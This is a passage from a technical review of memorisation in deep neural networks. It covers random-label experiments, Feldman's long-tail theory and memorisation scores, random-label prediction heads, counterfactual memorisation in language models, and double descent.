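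Sterkenburg and colleagues see a more general gap in such explanations. In classical theory, "simple" describes a set of classifiers, and a theorem connects it to generalisation. The researchers know of no comparable theorem for the newer accounts, in which "simple" describes a single solution. Whether a solution counts as simple also depends on how one chooses to describe it. To explain why a network generalises on photographs, one must show both that SGD prefers small norms or smooth functions and why the right answers for photographs have that property.

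### Regular patterns before noise

The ability to fit random labels also does not show that networks memorise true labels in the same way. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) looked for differences between training on true labels and training on random ones, using MLPs on MNIST and CNNs on CIFAR-10.

In one experiment, researchers trained an MLP for a single epoch from 100 different random starts and counted how often it misclassified each of 1,000 examples. With real data, the network got many examples right nearly every time and others wrong nearly every time. With noise in place of the images, error rates differed between examples no more than chance would produce. Consistently easy examples make sense if the network learns patterns that many images share, but there would be little reason for them if it stored each example separately.

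The group then replaced between 20 and 80 per cent of the training labels with random ones. The network learned the regular patterns first. Accuracy on held-out images peaked before the network had fitted most of the training set, then fell as the network went on to fit the wrong labels.

They also counted how many held-out images lay so close to a boundary between classes that an invisibly small change to the pixels could alter the predicted class. This share rose sharply as the network began to fit the noise, which suggests that memorising requires more intricate boundaries. Dropout was the most effective regulariser at slowing the fit to random labels without lowering accuracy on real data. Regularisers can therefore affect how fast a network memorises, even if many networks still memorise the labels eventually.

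A survey, *Memorization in deep learning* (2024), explains the order by how the training updates add up. Suppose 40 per cent of the images of handwritten 3s get labels drawn at random from the ten digits. About a tenth of these labels will be correct by chance, so 64 per cent of the 3s are still labelled "3" and 4 per cent carry each of the other labels. An untrained network gives each digit a probability of about 0.1. Using the derivative of cross-entropy given earlier, we find that the 3s on average push the logit of "3" up by 0.64 − 0.1 = 0.54 and every other logit down by 0.06. The updates from the correct labels add up, while those from the wrong labels mostly cancel. If all the labels are random, each digit gets a share of 0.1 and the average push is zero, which may partly explain why fitting random labels starts so slowly.

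*On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* (2021) describes a related result for deep linear networks, which have several layers but no activation function and are much better understood mathematically than ordinary networks. They learn the strongest correlations between inputs and outputs first, and noise late in training.

The cancelling argument depends on the wrong labels being scattered. If labellers consistently mistake one kind of cat for a dog, those errors add up just as correct labels do, and a network could learn them early. This fits the suggestion by Northcutt's group that networks pick up labellers' systematic mistakes.

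### What random labels still teach a network

A network can't learn what a frog looks like from random labels, but it may still learn something useful from the images. Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) tested this in *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* They trained a VGG16 network on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images with random labels, then continued training it on 25,000 other images. In one setup, this network learned the second set faster than a network starting from scratch, whether the new labels were true or random.

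Training can enlarge the weights, which changes the effective step size. The group ruled this out as the explanation by scaling the weights back to their original overall size before the second stage, after which the advantage remained. The advantage was only in speed, and on true labels the final test accuracy was lower than without the random-label training.

Part of the benefit comes from the filters in the first layer. Small patches of a photograph vary much more in some ways than in others. For example, neighbouring pixels tend to get brighter or darker together. The main directions of this variation are called principal components. Maennel and colleagues proved that, for normally distributed inputs and initial weights that favour no direction, training on random labels aligns the principal components of the first-layer weights with those of the data. The proof uses a symmetry argument.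 Since neither the random labels nor the initial weights favour any direction, any preferred directions in the trained weights must come from the inputs. Photographs aren't normally distributed, but the group measured nearly the same alignment on CIFAR-10, with both random and true labels.

To check that this alignment caused the faster learning, they skipped the random-label training and drew new first-layer filters at random with the same variances and correlations as the trained ones. In a small CNN, this reproduced almost the whole benefit. They then constructed filters for three convolutional layers from the statistics of the images alone. After 100 training steps on true labels, a network with these filters had a test accuracy of 40 per cent, compared with 31 per cent for the usual random start. After 1,000 steps the figures were 56 and 53 per cent. Most of what the early layers gain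 from random labels therefore seems to be information about how the pixels vary together, which requires no labels.

The later layers can undo this gain. With a different scale of initial weights and a different number of random classes, the same VGG16 network learned the second set more slowly than a network trained from scratch. Many units in its later layers had become so specialised that they output zero for most new images, which left less of the network available for the new task. Widening the network reduced the problem.

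### Twenty networks with the same random labels

A network that has memorised random labels might always give a new image the label of the most similar training image. Networks that judged similarity in the same way would then make the same predictions on new images, even though the predictions would be useless. Attri and Guth (2026) tested this in a preprint, *Memorization in image classification*, using three groups of 20 CNNs. One group was trained on CIFAR-10 with true labels, another on CIFAR-10 with random labels, and the third on random pixels in place of the images. Within each group, the networks had the same training data and differed only in their initial weights.

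They measured disagreement with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the uncertainty of the networks' averaged prediction minus the average uncertainty of their individual predictions. If two networks both assign "cat" a probability of 1, both uncertainties are zero, so the divergence is zero. If one assigns "cat" a probability of 1 and the other does the same for "dog", their individual uncertainties are still zero, but their averaged prediction is split evenly between the two classes, so the divergence is high.

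By the end of training, the networks in each group agreed almost perfectly on the training images. On test images, the true-label networks also largely agreed, but the random-label networks became more confident and disagreed more as training went on. The random-pixel networks disagreed about as much as 20 equally confident networks would if they chose classes at random, and the random-label networks disagreed somewhat less. Attri and Guth add that in further runs, for which they published no figures, the random-label networks' answers for test images were spread evenly over the ten classes.

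How a memorising network classifies new images therefore depends heavily on its random initial weights, not just on the training set and architecture. This is evidence against the idea that all such networks look up the nearest training image using the same measure of similarity, though each network could still be using its own measure.

Attri and Guth also trained a network of this type on subsets of between 3,125 and 50,000 images. If it memorised each image separately, it should need to see each one equally often, however many others there were. Instead, it needed fewer epochs when the training set was larger. The number of epochs until it fitted 95 per cent of the training labels was roughly

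t = a + b/n,

where n is the number of training images. For random labels, a was 34.7 and b was about 75,000. With 3,125 images this gives 34.7 + 24 = 58.7 epochs, and with 50,000 images it gives 34.7 + 1.5 = 36.2. The value of b was nearly the same for all three kinds of data, between 72,000 and 78,000, but a was only 10.3 for true labels and was 29.4 for random pixels.

Multiplying both sides of the formula by n gives the total number of times the network processes an image, 34.7n + 75,000. This looks like about 35 passes per image plus a fixed start-up period, which is roughly 700 training steps at the batch size of 108. A network might need those steps to reach a state from which it can learn quickly, whatever the data. If so, a larger set needs fewer passes per image mainly because the start-up period is spread over more images. Attri and Guth do not settle on a mechanism and present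 the formula only as a compact description. It is based on one training run for each of five dataset sizes.

The result also conflicts with an earlier finding by Arpit and colleagues that larger datasets took more epochs to fit completely, and that the increase was much steeper when part of the data was noise. They used a different network, replaced images rather than labels with noise, and trained to 100 per cent accuracy instead of 95. The last few examples can take a long time to fit, so the choice of threshold may matter, but neither experiment shows which difference is responsible.

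### Disagreement as an estimate of test error

Even networks trained on true labels disagree about some new images. Nakkiran and Bansal (2020) trained pairs of networks on separate training sets and found that the share of test images on which the two disagreed was almost equal to their test error. This is surprising because two networks that each have an error of 10 per cent could disagree on anything from none of the images, if they made identical mistakes, to 20 per cent, if they never misclassified the same image.

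In *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021), Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues found nearly the same equality between test error and disagreement for two networks trained on the same data with different seeds. They tested ResNets on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. The test error was typically between 1 and 1.3 times the disagreement. Measuring disagreement requires no labels, so it can be used to estimate accuracy on unlabelled images.

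The average disagreement between two networks equals their average error if the networks are well calibrated as a group. Suppose that, of many networks trained with different seeds, 80 per cent call an image a cat and 20 per cent a dog. Two networks picked at random agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, so they disagree with probability 0.32. Calibration means that, among all the images with this split, 80 per cent are cats and 20 per cent are dogs. The average error is then 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8, which is also 0.32. The same calculation works for any split.

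Jordan's 60,000 CIFAR-10 runs allow a rough check. If two runs misclassify an image independently, each with probability ε, the probability that exactly one is right is 2ε(1 − ε). Jordan's formula for the scatter between runs gave a standard deviation of 0.145 points, which implies that ε(1 − ε) averages about 0.021 over the test images, so exactly one of two runs is right on about 4.2 per cent of them. The runs will also give different wrong answers on some images, so the total disagreement is somewhat higher and not far from the average error of 5.6 per cent.

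Networks that have memorised random labels also satisfy the equality, though not usefully. If two of them choose independently and evenly among ten classes, they disagree 90 per cent of the time, and each is wrong equally often.

Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, argue that the theory explains less than it appears to. Its definition of calibration is so strong that the equality follows almost immediately, and the theory doesn't explain why trained networks should be calibrated. Checking calibration on a new dataset also requires labels, which the method was supposed to make unnecessary. Assuming that calibration carries over from the old data is risky, because they found that it gets worse as the networks disagree more, which is when an estimate of the error would be most useful.

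Jiang and colleagues had themselves found exceptions when the test images differed in style from the training images. For networks pre-trained on ImageNet, the equality failed between photographs and sketches in both directions, and from photographs to cartoons, but it held approximately for the other combinations of styles they tried. *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026) reports a starker exception for random forests, which combine many decision trees. With label noise in the data, two forests disagreed on 1.4 per cent of examples but were wrong on 15.4 per cent. Both had learned the underlying pattern, so they made mostly the same predictions, but the noisy test labels often differed from that pattern. Low disagreement shows that training gives consistent results, which may still be wrong.

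### Random labels outside image classification

Neural networks can fit random labels on inputs other than photographs, and other kinds of model can fit random labels too. The construction with 2n + d weights works for any distinct inputs, and networks can fit inputs made of random numbers as easily as pictures. Belkin and colleagues (2018) showed that kernel machines, which classify an input by its similarity to the training examples, can also fit their training data perfectly and still generalise. Wilson and Izmailov (2020) reproduced the random-label experiments with Gaussian processes, a statistical method that assigns probabilities to whole functions. The puzzle therefore concerns flexible models in general, although different kinds may generalise for different reasons.

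There is less evidence on how memorisation works with other kinds of data. Attri and Guth cite work by Jamadandi and colleagues (2025) on graph neural networks, which make predictions about linked items such as papers that cite one another. How much these networks memorised depended on how informative the structure of the data was, which is consistent with the contrast between true and random labels on images. Attri and Guth leave open whether their own findings extend to other architectures, other kinds of data and larger models, or to memorisation that nobody set up deliberately, such as the facts a language model retains from its training text.

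## Measuring which training images are memorised

To find out which labels a network memorises when the labels are correct, researchers need a measure of memorisation for each image.

### Why a network might have to memorise rare images

In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2019) argued that a classifier must memorise some labels to be as accurate as possible. He treats each class as a mixture of subpopulations. Pictures of birds, for example, differ in species, angle and background. A few subpopulations are common, but a long tail of others are so rare that a training set contains at most one example of each.

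Suppose a training set of n images has one picture of an owl in flight, and nothing else in the set suggests that such a picture shows a bird. A network that memorises its label will probably also classify other flying owls correctly. If about one image in n shows a flying owl, memorising the label lowers the error rate by about 1/n. If such pictures hardly ever recur, memorising it gains almost nothing. One example isn't enough to distinguish these cases, so to benefit from the useful examples, the network must also memorise the useless ones, including some with wrong labels. However, memorising a wrong label is unnecessary and can do harm when the image resembles many correctly labelled ones.

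Feldman's main theorem puts a price on not memorising. If a kind of image has frequency α, the chance that it appears exactly once among n examples is proportional to α(1 − α)^(n−1). The expected frequency of a kind that has appeared once is therefore

τ = average of α²(1 − α)^(n−1) / average of α(1 − α)^(n−1),

where both averages run over the possible frequencies. For every such example that a classifier gets wrong, its expected error is at least τ above the best achievable.

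Feldman calculates this for 50,000 examples of 50,000 kinds whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, so the frequency of the i-th most common kind is proportional to 1/i. Here τ is about 0.47/n, and about 17 per cent of the examples are the only one of their kind. With ten equally common classes, guessing the labels of these kinds instead of memorising them is wrong 90 per cent of the time, which raises the error by 0.17 × 0.9 × 0.47, or about 7 percentage points. The best possible classifier has an error of about 15 per cent in this setting, so this is an increase of nearly half.

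The theorem assumes that the network can't predict the label of a rare kind from the other kinds, and not memorising lowers accuracy by a large amount only if many kinds have frequencies near 1/n. Whether photographs meet these conditions is an empirical question. Feldman cites indirect evidence from differentially private training, which limits how much any one example can affect the trained network. Networks trained this way reached 98 per cent accuracy on MNIST and 82.7 per cent on SVHN's house numbers, compared with 99.2 and 92.8 per cent for the same networks without the limit. But private training also adds noise, which could lower accuracy by itself.

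To test the theory directly, one needs to know which labels a network has memorised. Feldman defines the memorisation of training image i as

mem(i) = P(correct on image i after training on the full set) − P(correct on image i after training on the set without it),

where the probabilities are over random seeds. A score of 0 means that the network would have classified the image equally well without training on it. A score of 1 means that it always gets the image right after training on it and never otherwise.

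An image left out of training is equivalent to a test image, so the average score over the training set equals, in expectation, the generalisation gap. The small Inception network in the random-label experiments would therefore have had an average score of about 0.14 on true CIFAR-10 labels and 0.90 on random ones.

### Leaving out many images at once

Applying the definition directly means retraining the network many times without each image. For a set of 50,000 images, getting the standard deviation of each score below 0.1 would take millions of training runs. Training the 50-layer ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 took about four hours on one graphics processor, so a million runs would have taken more than 450 years on the same processor.

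Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, used the same set of runs to measure memorisation of every training image. They trained each network on a random 70 per cent of the training set. In 4,000 runs, any given image was in the training data about 2,800 times and absent about 1,200 times. An image's memorisation score is the networks' accuracy on it in the runs that included it, minus their accuracy in the runs that didn't.

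Suppose the networks classify an unusual picture of a bee correctly in 99 per cent of the 2,800 runs that include it in training and in 30 per cent of the 1,200 runs that leave it out. The picture's score is 0.99 − 0.30 = 0.69, with a standard error of √(0.99 × 0.01/2,800 + 0.30 × 0.70/1,200), or about 0.013. Each run also leaves out 15,000 other images at random, so their effects average out.

The 70 per cent figure is a compromise, because larger subsets would be closer to the full training set but would leave fewer runs without each image. The CIFAR-100 networks trained on the subsets averaged 72.3 per cent test accuracy, compared with about 76 per cent for the full set. Left-out images were therefore somewhat harder to predict than in a true leave-one-out test, so the scores should be slightly too high on average.

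The same runs also measure influence, the effect of a training image on a particular test image. Memorisation is a training image's influence on itself. If networks classify a test image correctly in 80 per cent of the runs that included a given training image and 55 per cent of the others, the training image's influence on that test image is 0.25.

Since these networks fit nearly every image they train on, the first probability in the score is usually close to 1. The score is roughly 1 minus the accuracy on the image when the networks train without it, which measures how hard the image is to predict from the rest of the data. This allows approximations that need less computation. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, a survey by Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), describes one that counts how often a network classifies an image correctly during a single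 run. It had a rank correlation of 0.85 with accuracy on held-out images.

### What the scores showed

Feldman and Zhang measured memorisation on MNIST with a small Inception network, and on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet with a ResNet-50, using 2,000 runs for ImageNet. Images with memorisation scores near 0 looked typical of their class, while those with scores near 1 were unusual, ambiguous or mislabelled. On CIFAR-100, 18,099 of the 50,000 training images scored at least 0.25. On ImageNet, about 32 per cent scored at least 0.3, and removing them from the training set lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 for removing the same number at random. The memorised images were slightly more useful for test accuracy than average, although many looked like bad data.

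The theory predicts that many memorised images should each help the classifier with a few similar test images. Feldman and Zhang searched for pairs of training and test images from the same class in which the training image had a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and an influence of at least 0.15 on the test image.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-influence pairs | 35 | 1,015 | 1,641 |
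| Different test images in these pairs | 33 | 888 | 1,462 |
| Share of the test set (%) | 0.33 | 8.88 | 2.92 |
| Test images with only one such training image | 31 | 774 | 1,298 |

Chance can't explain these pairs, because with 4,000 runs the standard error of an influence estimate is at most 0.017, which puts the threshold of 0.15 almost nine standard errors from zero. When Feldman and Zhang ran the CIFAR-100 search twice with 2,000 runs each, they found 1,095 and 1,062 pairs, and about 82 per cent of the pairs in each list also appeared in the other. Noise mainly adds or removes pairs whose estimated influence is near the threshold.

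MNIST has only a few pairs because its digits vary little and each class has about twelve times as many training examples as a CIFAR-100 class. A researcher who had tested only MNIST would have concluded that memorisation hardly matters.

Feldman and Zhang then removed the training images in the CIFAR-100 pairs, at most 2 per cent of the training set, and trained 100 new networks. Average test accuracy fell from 76.06 to 73.52 per cent. On the 888 affected test images it fell from 72.14 to 45.38 per cent. These images make up 8.88 per cent of the test set, so their drop accounts for 2.38 of the 2.54 points lost overall. The removed images therefore had little effect on accuracy on the rest of the test set.

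Removing the same training images would probably reduce accuracy less on a fresh test set, because Feldman and Zhang chose them for their effect on the original test images. If the theory is right, other memorised images would matter for the fresh set.

The scores depend little on the network's design. On CIFAR-100, Feldman and Zhang compared ResNet-50 with ResNet-18, Inception and DenseNet (a CNN in which each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers in its block). The memorised images and high-influence pairs overlapped strongly across the networks, and differed most between networks with different accuracies. One would expect this if the scores mostly reflect how unusual an image is within its dataset.

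### A shortcut through the last layer

Feldman and Zhang also tried to save computation by retraining only the last layer. They trained one ResNet-50 on all of CIFAR-100 and recorded its representation of every image just before the output layer. They then trained 4,000 new output layers on these representations, each using a random 70 per cent of the images. This was 720 times faster than training whole networks.

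The shortcut found 38 images with a memorisation score of at least 0.25, instead of 18,099. A lack of capacity is unlikely to explain the lower count, because the output layer has more than 200,000 weights. The earlier layers had already been trained on every image, including those left out of a new output layer's training. Their representations of the odd images were close to those of other images in the same class, so the output layer could classify the odd images without memorising anything.

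The test accuracies fit this explanation. The new output layers, trained on only 70 per cent of the images, reached 75.8 per cent, almost the same as the original network and well above the 72.3 per cent of whole networks trained on 70 per cent. Most of the memorisation must therefore take place before the last layer, so holding an image back only from the last layer doesn't really leave it out of training. The shortcut also identified 457 pairs as high-influence, but most showed no visual similarity.

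### Near-duplicates and wrong labels

The theory is about rare kinds of image, but two photographs of the same scene, one in the training set and one in the test set, would also form a high-influence pair. Feldman and Zhang found that influences above 0.4 almost always came from near-duplicates or photographs taken together, especially in CIFAR-100. Memorising one of these training images helps a model classify the matching test image, but may not help it classify users' photographs.

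More than 80 per cent of the influences were below 0.4. Most of those pairs looked alike but did not come from the same series of photographs, which makes them better evidence for the theory. But Barz and Denzler found duplicates for about 1,000 CIFAR-100 test images, close to the number affected (888), and Feldman and Zhang do not report how many images are in both groups. This overlap is less of a concern for the ImageNet pairs.

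A high score also doesn't distinguish a rare image from a mislabelled one. Li and colleagues give the example of a lobster against a cluttered background and a crab labelled "lobster". A network trained without either image would probably get both labels wrong, so both would score highly. They argue that research on memorisation too often treats the two as one problem, although a network should learn from the lobster and ignore the crab's label. Feldman's theory explains why the network can't do this from one example, while a person who already knows what lobsters look like can.

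Wrong labels are probably a minority of the memorised images. Northcutt's group found errors in about 6 per cent of the CIFAR-100 test labels. At the same rate, the training set would have about 2,900 wrong labels. Even if the networks had memorised every mislabelled image, these would make up 16 per cent of the 18,099 memorised images. This is a rough estimate, because the true error rate may be higher and many images are ambiguous without being clearly mislabelled.

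*SoK* (2023), an overview of research on memorisation, points out that a network may memorise even a correctly labelled rare image without this having a noticeable effect on any test image. In *Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores*, Do, Chandrasekaran and Alabi (2025) deliberately made useless images with high memorisation scores from MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10. They treated an image's pixels as a matrix and replaced it with its pseudoinverse, a generalised form of matrix inverse.

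### Random-label heads

In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) measure memorisation without leaving any images out of training. They train a network on the true labels and add a second output layer, or head. Each training image gets a fixed random label, one of 10,000 for CIFAR-100, which the extra head learns to predict from the network's representation. The extra head's errors don't change the rest of the network, so the measurement doesn't affect normal training. If the head predicts the random labels accurately, the representation must contain enough detail to identify individual images.

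On ImageNet, the head learned about 70 per cent of its random labels when attached to a trained vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. The head failed when Becker and colleagues attached it to the same network with untrained weights, so the detail it relies on comes from training.

Becker and colleagues averaged the head's accuracy on each CIFAR-100 image over 50 runs and found that these averages had a correlation of only 0.08 with Feldman and Zhang's scores. Noise doesn't explain the low correlation, because repeated measurements of the head's accuracy correlated with each other at about 0.9.

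The two methods measure different things. A network can classify an ordinary picture of a bee without having trained on it, so the picture's score is near 0. The picture's representation may still be distinctive enough for the head to recall its random label. The methods also differ on two very similar pictures of a rare kind. If a network memorises both, leaving one out changes little because the other remains, so both get low scores.

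Becker and colleagues conclude that Feldman's score measures generalisation from the rest of the training set to one image. This is fair, because the score is roughly 1 minus the network's accuracy on the image when trained without it. But the long-tail theory is about labels that a network couldn't otherwise predict, so Feldman's score is the right one for testing it. A weakness of the head is that it could do well without the network having stored these particular images, if the features finely separate all images, including ones the network never trained on.

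Researchers can also use the head to suppress memorisation. Becker and colleagues added a penalty that changes the network's features whenever the head predicts its random labels correctly. On CIFAR-100, the penalty lowered test accuracy, while training accuracy stayed the same. Test accuracy fell less on Barz and Denzler's repaired version of the test set, so duplicates explain part of the drop. On a version of ImageNet with few images in some classes, the penalised network failed to learn classes with fewer than 80 training images. Both results support the claim that memorisation helps with rare examples.

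On the full ImageNet, however, the penalty raised test accuracy by 1.5 points, to 68.5 per cent. The gain disappeared when the group trained on much smaller subsets. The group suggests that memorisation helps when examples are scarce and can hurt when there are enough to learn the general pattern.

The penalty applied only to the last layer, and heads attached to layers 2 to 6 became better at predicting random labels, so the memorisation had partly moved to earlier layers. When the group penalised all twelve layers, they suppressed memorisation throughout the network, but test accuracy no longer improved. The earlier improvement therefore doesn't show that the ImageNet network would be more accurate without memorising.

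### Combining memorised images

In Feldman's account, a memorised image helps only with new images of the same kind. In *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025) tested whether it can also help when it appears in a new combination. Each example consists of three MNIST digits, and the network has to predict their sum. They added ten characters from Omniglot, a collection of handwritten letters from many alphabets, gave each a value from 0 to 9 and used each in only one training example.

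One appearance is enough to work out an unknown character's value. If a 3, a 1 and the character add up to 11, the character must be worth 7. Zhou and colleagues prove that, similarly, a linear model can recover a feature that appears once if the other features in the same example are common. Any error in that example's label carries over to the recovered value.

Each test example combines two of the ten characters, which never happened in training. Three of the four networks process each image separately with a ResNet-18 and then combine the results. The fourth mixes the images from the first layer on.

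| How the network combines the images | Test loss without weight decay | Test loss with strong weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Adds three separate outputs | 0.18 | 2.87 |
| Linear layer on three representations | 0.17 | 1.55 |
| Two-layer network on three representations | 0.14 | 0.64 |
| Mixes the images from the start | 22.97 | 23.65 |

Without weight decay, all four networks fitted their training data almost perfectly. The first three could reuse the memorised characters in new sums, but the fourth could not, so memorisation helped only when the design kept the images separate. Strong weight decay raised the training loss slightly and the test loss much more, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the loss of memorisation. Weight decay has other effects too, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of memorisation.

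The test used the same ten drawings as the training set, so it shows that networks can recombine memorised images, but not that they would recognise the same character in another person's handwriting. A separate experiment with rare 9s used new handwriting, and again the first three designs did well and the fourth did much worse.

### Memorised texts

The leave-out method also works for language models, which learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) replaced accuracy on a label with the share of a document's tokens that a model predicts correctly. For each of three text collections, the researchers trained 400 models, each on a random quarter of about 2.1 million documents, so about 100 models had trained on any given document and 300 had not.

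On news articles, the models correctly predicted 47.6 per cent of tokens in their training documents and 31.1 per cent in new ones, which implies an average score of about 0.16. An article in capital letters scored 0.65. Tables, lists and texts in several languages also scored highly, followed by reports of specific events. Two articles about stock options, written from the same template, scored only 0.04, because models trained without one of them had still been trained on many similar articles.

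Unlike the image classifiers, these models failed to learn some of their training data. The hardest texts had low scores because even models trained on them predicted them badly. Texts of medium difficulty had the highest scores.

The method was designed to ignore common text, and Zhang and colleagues found that scores fell as the number of duplicates rose. A passage that appears thousands of times in the training data might therefore score close to zero even though the model can reproduce it. The score is useful for finding rare information that a model learned from a single document, but not for listing everything the model can reproduce. *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, notes that researchers do not yet know how this measure relates to other kinds of memorisation.

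The models were also small, with about 112 million parameters, and were trained for 60 passes through their data. Larger language models are usually trained on each text far fewer times, and training hundreds of them to measure memorisation would take too much compute. Some researchers use less demanding methods instead. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) tested the long-tail theory on language tasks with influence functions, which use derivatives to estimate the effect of removing an example without retraining. Li and colleagues count its results as support for the theory, but note that such estimates become less accurate for deep networks. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) restates the leave-out definition and proposes a more efficient measure for large language models.

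Becker and colleagues also tried their random-label heads on RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, which they trained to sort questions by topic. The heads did best at the seventh of its twelve layers, whereas in the ImageNet network they did better in the later layers. Suppressing memorisation did not improve test accuracy on this task.

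## Varying network size and training time

A network can memorise labels only if it has enough weights and trains for long enough. Researchers have varied network size and training time to measure how test error changes as a network goes from fitting part of its training set to fitting all of it. The interpolation threshold is the size or training time at which the network first fits the whole training set.

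Classical statistics predicts a U-shaped curve. It splits a model's average squared error on new data into three parts:

error = bias² + variance + label noise.

If a model is trained on many different training sets, its bias is the gap between its average prediction and the truth, and its variance is the scatter of the individual predictions around that average. A model with few weights has a large bias because it can't represent the pattern. Adding weights lowers the bias but raises the variance, since the model increasingly fits accidents of its training set. The test error therefore first falls and then rises, and the textbook advice is to choose the size at the bottom of this U-shaped curve, where the training error is still above zero.

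In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) followed the test error curve past the interpolation threshold. They gave a model N random features, each a fixed wave-like function of the pixels, and trained only the weights that combine them into scores for the ten digits. When there were more features than training images, many choices of weights fit the training data perfectly, and the researchers chose the one with the smallest norm. With 10,000 MNIST training images, the test error followed the expected U and peaked at N = 10,000, where the model could not classify digits at all. With still more features, the error fell below the bottom of the U. They named this shape double descent, although *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) traces it to work by Opper three decades earlier.

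Belkin and colleagues found a similar curve for networks with one hidden layer, trained on 4,000 MNIST images. A network with H hidden units has 795H + 10 parameters, and it has to match ten output values for each image, or 40,000 numbers. The threshold was at about 40,000 parameters, which is 50 hidden units. Classification can take fewer parameters than this count suggests, because the correct class only needs the highest score. The Inception network in the random-label experiments fitted 95 per cent of ImageNet's labels with far fewer than the billion or so parameters that the same count gives for ImageNet.

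### Why the error peaks

A linear model with as many weights as data points shows where the peak comes from. Suppose the true output always equals an input's first feature. Two training examples have the features (1, 0) and (1, 0.1), so both should have the label 1, but an error has turned the second label into 1.2. Now compare three models on a new input, (1, −1), whose true output is also 1:

- **One weight, for the first feature:** the best fit is 1.1, so the prediction is 1.1.
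- **Two weights:** an exact fit requires w_1 = 1 and w_1 + 0.1 × w_2 = 1.2, so w_2 = 2. The prediction is 1 − 2 = −1.
- **Three weights:** add an irrelevant third feature, which is 1 for the first example and −1 for the second. Many exact fits now exist, and the one with the smallest norm is about (1.10, 0.06, −0.10). The prediction is 0.94 or 1.13, depending on whether the new input's third feature is 1 or −1.

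The model with two weights has only one exact fit. Its two examples differ by just 0.1 in the second feature, so it needs a large weight on that feature to reproduce a label error of 0.2. Adding the third feature helps because it also distinguishes the examples.

With random features, there is a formula for the effect. Take n examples with p features each, all drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, and label noise with variance σ². If the model uses the exact fit with the smallest norm whenever several exist, the noise adds an average of

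σ² × p/(n − p − 1) for p < n − 1, and σ² × n/(p − n − 1) for p > n + 1

to the squared error on new data. For 100 examples, this gives:

| Number of weights | Error added by the noise (multiples of σ²) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 |
| 50 | 1.0 |
| 90 | 10 |
| 110 | 11 |
| 200 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 |

The average is infinite from 99 to 101 weights. The formula covers only the variance, but beyond the threshold the smallest-norm fit also misses part of the true pattern, so the total error can stop falling or rise. Double descent does not mean that larger models always generalise better, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out.

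The second descent depends on choosing a good fit among the many available. Zhang and colleagues showed in their random-label study that, for linear models whose weights start at zero, SGD ends at the fit with the smallest norm. In the MNIST experiment, Belkin's group found that this norm was largest at the threshold and then fell as they added more features. In a simpler case, they fitted curves to ten points. The curve built from 40 random features had a norm of about 695, while the one built from 4,000 was visibly smoother and had a norm of 159.

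It is less clear why SGD finds good fits in deep networks. According to *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), theorists can derive the peak rigorously for linear regression, random features and kernel methods, but they have no complete theory of it. *New Multiple Descent Phenomena Induced by Heterogeneous Data* (2026) shows that even linear random-feature models can have several peaks, without any label noise, when the training data come from sources with different statistics.

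### Width, training time and number of examples

In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) looked for the same curve in modern networks. In their best-known experiment, they trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10. The four groups of layers in this network have k, 2k, 4k and 8k filters, and the researchers varied k up to the standard value of 64. They gave 15 per cent of the training images a random wrong label and trained every network for 4,000 epochs.

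As network width increased, test error fell, rose to a peak near the interpolation threshold and fell again. More label noise, more training images and data augmentation all make a training set harder to fit. Each moved the threshold to wider networks, and the peak moved with it. This is much stronger evidence that the peak and the threshold are connected than a single curve would be.

To compare different kinds of change on one scale, the group defined the effective model complexity of a training procedure as the largest number of examples on which its average training error is close to zero. In practice, they counted an error of up to 10 per cent as close to zero. They conjecture that raising this complexity lowers the test error when the complexity is well below or well above the number of training examples, and can raise the error only when the two are close. The group acknowledges that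 the conjecture doesn't specify how close, which makes it hard to refute.

Longer training raises a network's effective complexity, so a wide network can cross the threshold during a single run. In ResNet-18s trained with 20 per cent label noise, the test error of wide networks fell, rose and fell again. Medium-width networks only just fitted the training set by the end of training, and their test error fell and then rose, so stopping early was best. The test error of the narrowest networks fell throughout training.

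In *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026) trained MLPs on CIFAR-10 with 30 per cent of the labels wrong, and tracked correctly and wrongly labelled images separately. Their seven-layer MLP learned only the correctly labelled images for the first 100 epochs and then fitted the wrong labels, the same order that Arpit's group had found. The test loss rose as the MLP fitted the wrong labels, until about epoch 7,000, then fell again until training ended at epoch 100,000. Smaller MLPs with three and five layers fitted the labels about equally well but had no second descent even after a million epochs, so fitting the noise is not enough to cause one.

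Kubo and colleagues suggest that the seven-layer network handled the noise by separating wrongly labelled images from correctly labelled ones. In its later layers, the average activations for the two groups within the same class became less and less alike, which could allow the network to store the wrong labels without changing how it classified ordinary images. But the five-layer network separated the groups to about the same degree, so separation can't be the whole explanation.

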